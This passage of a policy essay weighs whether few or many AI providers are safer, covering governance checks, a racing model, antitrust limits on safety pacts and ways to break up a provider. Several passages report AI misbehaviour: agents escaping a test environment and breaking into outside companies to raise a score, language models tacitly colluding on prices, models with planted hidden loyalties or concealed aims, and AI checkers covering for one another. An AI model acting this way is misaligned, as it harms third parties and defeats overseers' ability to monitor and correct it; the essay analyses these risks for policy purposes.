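With several suppliers, one company's refusal doesn't deprive the military of AI, and it does little to stop a government determined to misuse it. Concentration makes abuse by either the company or the government more serious, because a sole supplier's refusal would be a veto, and the government would have a much stronger motive to take control of the company.

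### Who can stop the people in charge?

Several arrangements are meant to limit what a provider's leaders can do, but the leaders can change some of them.

| Check | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Anthropic, in training its general models but not all specialised ones | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI, in training its models | OpenAI |
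| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's board, a majority of which the trust can choose | Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders, even without the trustees' consent |
| The OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's board, whose members it appoints and can remove | The foundation's directors, within conditions agreed with two states' attorneys general |
| California's protection for whistleblowers | Large AI developers, in how they treat certain staff who report catastrophic risks | California's legislature |
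| Outside evaluations under the EU's code of practice | Providers that sign the code | The European Commission, though a provider can decline to sign |

Constitutions and specifications describe how a company wants its models to behave. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with such a document, and employees can cite it if a manager asks for an exception. But it can't stop a company from secretly training another model on different principles.

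Trusts and foundations are meant to give control to people who don't profit from the company. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in it. The OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, but it has a charitable mission. Other providers have less of this kind of oversight. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, shares with extra votes let the two founders outvote all other shareholders.

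Whistleblowers can reveal what outsiders can't see, if they know about it and can risk speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Auditors need access, as the experiment with the concealed aim showed. An audit that covers only released models would miss a model that a company's leaders kept for themselves.

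In the most serious test of a board's power so far, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal authority, but the employees had more power because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. They used that power to support their chief executive, but they could also use it against one who asked them to do something wrong, as long as the company still needs them to build and run its models.

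## Are a few providers safer than many?

If any large provider could cause a disaster, having fewer providers leaves fewer places where a disaster could start. But each remaining provider is then harder to do without, and its faults affect more people. Whether fewer is safer depends on which kind of failure is most worrying and on whether competition makes providers more or less careful.

### The case for a few

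A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help them slow AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Staff described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Companies can resist this pressure. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

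Fewer developers also means fewer places from which something dangerous can escape. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had left a locked test environment and broken into two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's rivals could not have prevented this by being more careful. But limiting the number of frontier developers may only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. In a post on AI policy, OpenAI predicts that risky abilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories", because open models will approach today's frontier.

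Money for safety might go further in a single company. Three laboratories that each spend $1 billion on much the same tests could merge and spend $3 billion on different ones. But the merged company could instead spend $1 billion and keep the rest, and it would have no rival to embarrass it. Laboratories can get some of the benefit without merging. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones already on sale. According to Lawfare, this may have been because sharing unreleased models would have worried regulators.

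A small number of companies is also easier to supervise. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk teams have (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). A government could arrange that at five companies, but hardly at the 85 organisations whose models were on OpenRouter in 2025. Agreements are also easier to reach and keep among fewer companies. If each company has an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three companies and 35% with ten. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published similar proposals for regulation within five weeks of one another, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

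### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a well-known mathematical version of the argument about racing. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by taking risks.

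Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to that team, because a success of its own is worth e more than a rival's, and success has probability s. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, since the team might have won anyway and would now have a more dangerous AI. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives

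s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. With µ = 2 and e = 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose s = 0.8 and run a 20% risk of disaster. Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity helps exactly as much as halving the number of teams.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the best team always wins, and it takes just enough risk to stop the second from overtaking it. Its safety is then Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 0.5, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

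| Whose capability teams know | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but the effect reverses when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8. At µ = 6, the risk is 0.5% with five teams and 2.1% with two.

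The race also becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. With five teams and µ = 4, the risk rises from zero when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities to 27% when they know every team's. Real developers are probably closest to full knowledge, because they publish test scores and can try one another's products, although they keep some models secret. That counts in favour of having fewer developers.

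The model can't show that a single provider would be safe. In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to cut safety, so it takes every precaution, and those precautions always prevent disaster. A real company without rivals can still cause a disaster through ignorance or carelessness. The model also assumes that every team suffers fully from a disaster, while a real company may bear only a small part of the harm it does to other people. Finally, the model describes a race with one winner, after which the losers no longer matter. In the 2026 market, the lead kept changing and several developers sold powerful AI models at once.

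### Is one failure enough?

Suppose each provider has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year, and failures are independent. With n providers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that they all fail is 0.02ⁿ.

| | One provider | Three providers | Ten providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| All fail | 2% | 0.0008% | almost zero |

The first line of figures applies if a single failure is enough to do the harm. For example, if thieves steal one company's model that can help people make a biological weapon, they can use it even if nine other companies kept theirs safe. In such cases, the risk with ten providers is about nine times the risk with one. To match the 2% risk of a sole provider, each of three providers would have to cut its own risk to about 0.67%.

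If customers are harmed only when every provider fails, the second line is the relevant one, and having three providers is 2,500 times as safe as having one. A hospital that loses its usual model can manage if another one works. Even if competition made each provider twice as likely to fail, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be 0.0064%.

Many harms fall between these extremes, because they affect only the provider's own customers. A sole provider has a 2% chance each year of harming every customer. Three providers of equal size are more likely to harm somebody, but each failure reaches only a third of customers. The average share of customers harmed each year is therefore 2% either way. Spreading customers across providers is still worthwhile if society can cope with three small failures more easily than with one that hits every hospital, bank and court together.

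Assuming that providers fail independently is optimistic, since different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Suppose that a quarter of each provider's risk comes from a shared cause that makes them all fail at once, such as a fault in software they all use. Each provider still has a 2% chance of failing, but the chance that all three fail is now about 0.5%, more than 600 times what it was, and it stays at about 0.5% even with ten providers. The chance that at least one fails drops from 5.9% to 4.9% with three providers, and from 18.3% to 14.5% with ten, because some failures now coincide. Shared causes therefore remove most of the protection that extra providers give against all of them failing at once, but only a little of the danger they add when a single failure is enough to cause serious harm.

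### What other providers can do about a failure

Another provider is useful in an emergency only if it has spare capacity. If three providers share the market equally and one stops, each of the others has to serve 50% more customers. With ten providers, the other nine each have to serve 11% more. In 2026, Anthropic received about 55% of what businesses spent on APIs, by Menlo's estimate, so its rivals would have had to more than double their service to replace it. Spending is only a rough guide to computing capacity, but replacing a leading provider overnight would have been difficult.

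Rivals can also expose one another's faults. They know where to look and can win customers by finding something, whereas a sole provider may prefer to stay quiet about its own faults. People who don't work for a competitor can find faults too. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for detecting sepsis sold by the medical software company Epic. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Finding such a fault requires independent testers with access to patients' records.

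Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm. They oppose attempts to keep advanced AI in a few hands. If many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit them all, as happened with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also doubt that such attempts would work for long, and a society that relied on them would be badly prepared when they failed.

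Some resilience depends little on the number of providers. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. These work whichever program caused the problem and however many companies sell such programs. Similar safeguards are attractive when a harm develops slowly enough to interrupt or can be undone afterwards. They are much less reassuring when a harm is enormous the first time it happens, which is the kind that people who favour few providers tend to have in mind.

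### Can AI systems keep one another honest?

If AI systems become too capable for people to check, other AI systems may have to do the checking. A common worry is that they would cover for one another. Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can readily avoid this, because collusion is fragile. Collusion is easier when the systems have similar aims, can build trust and meet the same situation repeatedly. Developers can remove these conditions by training the systems differently, giving them opposing jobs, erasing their memories between tasks and rewarding one system for finding faults in another's work.

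Using different models matters more for catching hidden dangers than using many systems. Suppose ten systems inspect a piece of work that contains a hidden danger, and each model has an 80% chance of failing to report it. If all ten systems are copies of one model and behave alike, the chance that none reports the danger is 80%. With five copies each of two models that fail independently, it is 64%. With one copy each of ten such models, it is 11%. A single provider could in principle train ten different models, but it would then be choosing the models that inspect its own work.

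The pricing experiments give some reason for doubt. Language models, sometimes from different companies, kept prices high without communicating or being told to collude. However, they met the same rivals for many rounds and profited from not undercutting them, and Drexler would remove both conditions. The results show that collusion can arise by itself in a badly designed arrangement, but not whether it would survive in a well-designed one. Models that share a blind spot can also miss a danger without colluding, and opposing incentives don't help with that.

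### Laws written for a few large developers

Governments have started to write AI laws that rely on there being few frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same revenue figure, and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law will also require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

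Such thresholds let a few officials concentrate on the companies most likely to build something dangerous, and they spare small firms the paperwork. But they measure size, which is becoming a less reliable sign of danger. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A single model above that level brings a developer under California's definition, so the leading companies may be covered anyway, but the companies behind them may not be. If better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability about sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below even the European threshold.

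A revenue threshold has a similar gap, because a small company that gives its model's weights away can earn very little while thousands of people run the model. These laws are a good test of whether governments can supervise a handful of big companies, but they do little about a dangerous ability once it has spread beyond those companies. Legislators can lower the thresholds, but regulators would then have to supervise many more developers.

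### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman want to end the race between laboratories, but they still defend competition because it gives people a choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. As Constantin points out, they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

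The yardstick they suggest is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four possibilities. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

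OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure the week before Altman and Brockman's post, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to him on 4 December. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but thought that using loss as a limit had three drawbacks. First, it covers only pre-training and misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also scores lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

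Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that limiting pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. He suggests also tracking a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

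In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). A limit on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, and companies that could no longer improve pre-training would presumably put more effort into everything else. A limit on perplexity alone looks too weak, but the objections don't count against agreed limits based on several measures.

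Publishing these figures is itself risky. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the racing model, better information about rivals often makes everyone less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues thought agreements might let teams escape the race altogether, and nobody can check an agreement without such information. Openness about capabilities is therefore much safer with an agreement than without one.

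### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts always treat price-fixing as illegal, but they judge most other agreements by weighing their harms to competition against their benefits to it, and safety is not clearly either. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

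An agreement to hold back better AI models has a similar problem, because it is meant to make companies improve their products more slowly than they would under competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the laboratories wanted one.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies had agreed to give subscribers less for their money. Huamani reports that they accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to doing it by agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*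 (Stan, 2026), their evidence is largely the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that the companies would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

Legal opinion is divided on whether Congress or the agencies should act. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law can distinguish a genuine safety agreement from a cartel or companies need clearer guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

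A small group of companies can agree on safety limits more easily than a large one, but for the same reasons it can agree more easily on prices or on keeping newcomers out. Meetings about safety give the companies a chance to make these other agreements, so suspicion is reasonable. A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey a law don't need a private agreement. Or it could supervise the talks, publish the terms and keep prices and customers off the agenda. Both options require a government to act quickly enough, and the companies were discussing private agreements because they doubted that one would.

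### One project for the West?

Some people would go further and merge the leading Western laboratories into a single project, perhaps under the US government, like the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this would end the race between Western companies but might intensify the race with China. A single project could have better security and give spies fewer places to attack, but a foreign government might try harder to steal what it held because it would be more valuable. A merger would also make a seizure of power easier by removing rivals who can limit one another's power. The paper finds the overall effect very unclear and leans tentatively against a merger. It puts more weight on making either arrangement safer than on choosing between them.

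The racing model gives some support to that caution. Suppose five Western teams and one Chinese team race with an enmity of 0.3, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. The product of enmity and the number of teams is 1.8. Merging the Western teams leaves two teams, but if the merger turns a commercial contest into a military one and enmity rises to 0.9, the product is still 1.8 and the danger is unchanged. A merger reduces the risk only if it doesn't frighten the other side too much. It would also be hard to reverse, since the government would have dissolved the companies that could have replaced a bad project.

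Matthew Barnett was less worried about concentration in his 2023 post on Drexler. He thought the advantage of having only a few developers to control roughly offset the danger of faults spreading from a few base models. He had no measurements, and there is no particular reason to expect the two effects to be the same size. They also apply to different faults. Central control works well for a fault that the provider knows about and wants to correct. A second provider is more useful when nobody has noticed the fault or the first provider put it there on purpose, as long as the rival model doesn't have the same fault and customers can switch to it.

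## Could a large AI provider be broken up?

If the market doesn't produce enough independent providers, a government could try to create them by dividing a large one into several companies. A break-up order, which lawyers call a structural remedy, requires a company to sell part of its business or turn that part into a separate company. The usual alternative is a conduct remedy, which leaves the company whole but restricts what it may do.

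### What a court needs before it can order a split

American antitrust law allows companies to be large. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids them to gain or keep a monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals, but a monopoly that results from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" is legal, as the Supreme Court put it in 1966. A court therefore can't break up a provider just because its model has bad values.

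Even a proven antitrust violation isn't enough to justify a breakup. Judge Amit Mehta explained the rules in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in which he decided the remedy for Google's illegal monopoly in internet search. A remedy should open the market to competition, take away the company's illegal gains and prevent further violations. Before ordering a breakup, a judge also needs clearer evidence that the illegal conduct was a significant cause of the company's market power.

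Courts have traditionally ordered splits when a monopoly arose from a merger or purchase. In 1961, for example, the Supreme Court made the chemical company du Pont sell its shares in General Motors. Leading AI developers built most of their models themselves, so this approach fits them poorly. It fits better with the stakes that cloud companies hold in them, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. But selling those stakes would leave the developers as large as before.

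Congress could pass a law that divides providers without waiting for a violation. It did something similar to banks in 1933, when it separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

### AT&T, Microsoft and Google

AT&T once owned most of America's local telephone networks as well as the main long-distance service. Rival long-distance companies had to connect through AT&T's local networks, so AT&T could hold them back by giving them poor connections. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and AT&T eventually agreed to a split that took effect in 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and research laboratory, and its local networks became seven regional companies. These had to give every long-distance carrier equal access, but each still had a near-monopoly on local calls in its region. One of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

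In 2000, a judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for its Windows operating system and one for applications. An appeals court reversed the order the following year. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts that the trial judge had not held an evidentiary hearing on remedies or properly explained the split. The appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law, but noted that a company that had grown as a single unit was hard to divide. The final remedy kept Microsoft whole and required it to share technical information that other companies needed to make their software work with Windows.

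Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly through exclusive contracts with phone makers, browser developers and mobile networks. The government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused on 2 September 2025, partly because Google had not used Chrome to break the law and owed some of its dominance to the quality of its search engine. About 20% of American searches went through Chrome's default setting, but the government's expert expected a sale to shift only 7% of the market to rivals. Chrome also depended on Google for sign-in, data storage and security, so Mehta thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". More than 80% of Chrome's users were outside the United States, the only market the case covered.

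AI influenced other parts of the decision more than the refusal to order a sale. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were using chatbots. Investors were also putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might compete with search. This made Mehta more willing to let Google keep paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. He also feared that banning the payments would hurt the companies receiving them. But he didn't think AI had already restored competition. Microsoft had added AI to its search engine, Bing, but as far as he knew, Bing hadn't gained market share.

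Mehta also wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to AI. His order bars exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app and lets AI companies such as OpenAI apply for some of the search data that Google now has to share. The order lasts six years, and a technical committee helps enforce it. A second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which runs to 95 pages, worked out the details that December.

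### What courts decided in 2026

A second case against Google looked more likely to lead to a break-up. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally forced website publishers to use its advertising software, DFP, if they wanted access to its advertising exchange, AdX. Google had acquired DFP by buying DoubleClick. The government asked Brinkema to order Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions and, if necessary, sell the rest of DFP.

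The two sides disagreed about whether a breakup or conduct rules carried more risk. The US Department of Justice argued that conduct rules would require Google to act against its own interests and the court to supervise it permanently. It also warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. Google replied that the exchange handled 55 million requests a second and had to keep working, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). In its brief, Google said that the government's only real reason for wanting a split was distrust.

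*DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order either sale or the publication of the auction code. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* describes one practical objection to a sale, that AdX had no obvious buyer. A frontier AI business could also be hard to sell, since many of the companies rich enough to buy one are already competitors. A court could avoid the need for a buyer by having the provider give its existing shareholders shares in each new company, as AT&T did.

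In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that the judges in the search and advertising cases left Google with the tools it had used to break the law. He points out that the Supreme Court has said hardship to the offender is no reason to refuse an effective breakup. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. His criticism is stronger in the advertising case, because the government's proposed breakup in the search case was a sale of Chrome, which Google hadn't used to break the law.

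The search case was still on appeal in early December 2026. The government wanted the appeals court to ban Google's payments for default placement (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states argued that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wanted the court to throw out the monopoly finding (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Both sides had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

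The Justice Department had left open the possibility of an appeal in the advertising case (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. An AI provider facing a break-up could argue, as Google did, that its product is good, that its parts depend on one another, and that its customers need it to keep working.

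### Four ways to divide a provider

A court or legislature that did want to split an AI provider would have to choose where to cut.

| Division | What the new companies duplicate | What they lose | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud from model | Very little | Joint planning of chips, data centres and models | One developer's model still does all the same work |
| Model from applications | Some sales, support and engineering | Quick feedback from products to training | The same model still runs the applications |
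| By customer group | Development of new models | Lessons from one group that help another | Each group may still have only one supplier |
| A copy of the weights for each | Development of new models | Part of the original computing capacity and staff | The same faults and values at first, and more places to steal the weights from |

Google sells cloud computing, develops Gemini and uses it in its own products, so a court could separate any of these activities from the others. Making the cloud business a separate company would remove its reason to favour Gemini over other developers' models when computing capacity is short. But Google designs its chips and models together, and the two companies would have to coordinate that work by contract. Separating cloud computing from model development would also change little at developers that already rent much of their computing, such as Anthropic.

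Separating models from applications is closer to what happened to AT&T. A company that sold only access to its model would no longer gain by slowing down a rival coding tool. But prices could rise if the model company and the application company both had market power, since each would add its own markup, like the separate makers of motors and pumps in Dai's argument. The separation also wouldn't change the model's values or who decides them.

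Dividing a provider by customer group might leave one company serving hospitals, another serving banks and a third serving the public. This would limit how many people a single executive could influence. But a hospital would have no more choice than before unless the new companies could compete for one another's customers. After AT&T was broken up, its regional companies each still dominated local calls in their own area.

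### What each company gets with a copy of the weights

If a large AI provider were split into three companies, each could start with a copy of its best model, because models are easy to copy. GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters and takes up about 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The companies would have to divide the provider's chips and researchers, however, and a court can't make researchers stay at the company it assigns them to. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the best researchers could all end up at the same company.

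Suppose a provider spends $10 billion a year developing models and splits into three equal companies. If each continues to spend $10 billion, they spend $30 billion in total, though customers may be no better off. If they divide the original budget, each has about a third of the computing. At the growth rates used earlier to convert computing into time, each would be about five to seven months behind where the undivided provider would have been. They could fall behind the best open-weight models, which trailed by about three months in December 2026, unless they raised more money or found better methods.

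A split would also help the rivals that stayed whole. If Anthropic split into three equal companies, each would have about 18% of API spending on Menlo's 2026 figures, and OpenAI would become the largest provider with 31%. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, would fall by about half, from about 4,080 to about 2,060. But all of Anthropic's former customers would still be using the same model at first.

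The new companies' models would start with the same values and faults. If someone had planted a hidden loyalty in the original model, each company would have a copy of it. The models might diverge as each company trained new ones, but the companies would start with the same data, methods and habits. Even models from unrelated developers make many of the same mistakes. Correcting a fault would also require a separate decision by each of the three companies, instead of a single decision by one.

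A breakup could change control of the company much faster than it could change the model's values. Three companies with separate boards could refuse one another's plans from the start, so an executive who wanted to corrupt every future model would need help from people at all three. This safeguard works only if the companies also have different owners. If a founder with extra voting rights received the same rights in each new company, the split would change little, so the breakup order would have to remove those rights or make the founder sell.

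### What else makes a split difficult

Businesses write instructions, tests and software for a particular model. A break-up could disrupt their work even if every successor company had a copy of the weights, because some businesses would have to move to another company's servers or change how their systems connect. A court could require the successors to keep the old model running for a few years, but they would then have less computing power for new models. Foreign customers would make a break-up harder, because other governments might want a say in how the company was divided.

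National security officials could object that a split would help foreign developers catch up. Defence officials made a related objection to the AT&T case in 1981, because the military relied on AT&T's unified telephone network. The objection would be serious if a split caused a delay of five to seven months and foreign competitors were only a few months behind. It would be weaker if several strong domestic developers remained, since the government could use their models instead.

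If a breakup left three companies with the same weights, a thief could target the one with the weakest security. New companies may take years to build security teams as good as their parent's. A court could delay transferring the most dangerous models until each successor passed a security test, but one company would still control those models in the meantime.

Long-term contracts for chips and data centres also make a breakup harder, because the payments would still be due afterwards. Suppose a provider has revenue of $30 billion a year and owes $12 billion a year under such contracts. A successor that took on half the payments but only a sixth of the revenue would owe $6 billion a year and earn $5 billion. Its failure would hurt data-centre owners and their lenders, and a government might rescue it to protect them. Lenders who expect a rescue may charge a large provider less interest than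 a small one, which would give the large provider another advantage of size.

### Remove the other advantages of size

Hanson's advice in *How Lumpy AI Services?* was to start with the other things that make technology companies large, and he lists four.

Companies have an incentive to form patent pools, in which they license their patents together, often to one another. A newcomer with no patents to offer may have to pay more for access. Changing this incentive would probably do little in AI, where computing, data and unpublished methods seem to be larger obstacles than patents.

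Hanson also mentions the fixed cost of complying with regulation. If a law costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million, but 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws reduce this problem by sparing smaller developers.

He also objects to taxes and rules that apply to trade between firms but not to the same work done inside one firm. Suppose a model developer charges a toolmaker $50, the toolmaker charges a software company $80, and the software company charges a hospital $100. A 2% tax on each sale comes to $4.60. If one company did all three jobs, the tax would be $2. A value-added tax removes this advantage by letting each company deduct the tax its suppliers have already paid.

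The last item is the lack of common carriage in new network industries. A common carrier, such as a railway, has to serve anyone who pays, on the same terms. Common carriage would stop an AI provider from favouring its own products, but would also make it harder for the provider to refuse dangerous customers. If the Pentagon wanted a model for mass surveillance and the law allowed this use, a strict common carrier would have to supply one. Common carriage would therefore shift power from private executives to governments and other customers.

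Hanson's list would make it easier for small firms to compete without requiring a judge to decide how to split a large one. But none of these changes would make it cheaper to train a frontier model, so they would do little about size that comes from efficiency.

### Rules for a provider that stays whole

Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue for broader regulation in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a few companies dominate important parts of the first three. They propose rules like those governments developed for networks and utilities, including separation of businesses, equal access, shared technical standards and price limits. They also suggest public AI services and user-owned cooperatives.

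A traditional way to regulate a utility's prices is to set its total revenue at

running costs + depreciation + r × capital,

where r is the return that the regulator allows on the money invested. With $4 billion in running costs, $3 billion in depreciation, $10 billion in capital and an 8% return, the company may collect $7.8 billion. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of raising money, the company has a reason to build more than it needs. AI prices have also fallen too quickly for this method, and a regulator who reviewed them annually would probably have set them far too high.

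Equal-access rules are easier to write because the regulator doesn't have to know the right price. A provider would have to offer rival toolmakers the same speed, usage limits and price that its own tool gets. But if everyone can use the leading model on good terms, fewer companies may have a reason to train their own, and more of the economy may share that model's faults.

Data portability rules let customers take their data to another provider. A law firm could move its conversation history, instructions and fine-tuning examples. It usually couldn't take the fine-tuned version of a closed model, because that would include the provider's weights. Portability makes leaving easier, but the firm would still need to test the new model and perhaps fine-tune it again.

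Governments can also supervise a company because others depend on it, even if it hasn't broken antitrust law. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial authorities oversee technology suppliers that are critical to banks and insurers. A similar law for AI providers could require backup arrangements, notice before a model changes and outside tests for shared faults. Inspectors would need more access to the models than customers have, because auditors with only customer access can miss a model's concealed aim.

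The measures affect different parts of the problem:

| Measure | Prices and access | Values of the model | Control of the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
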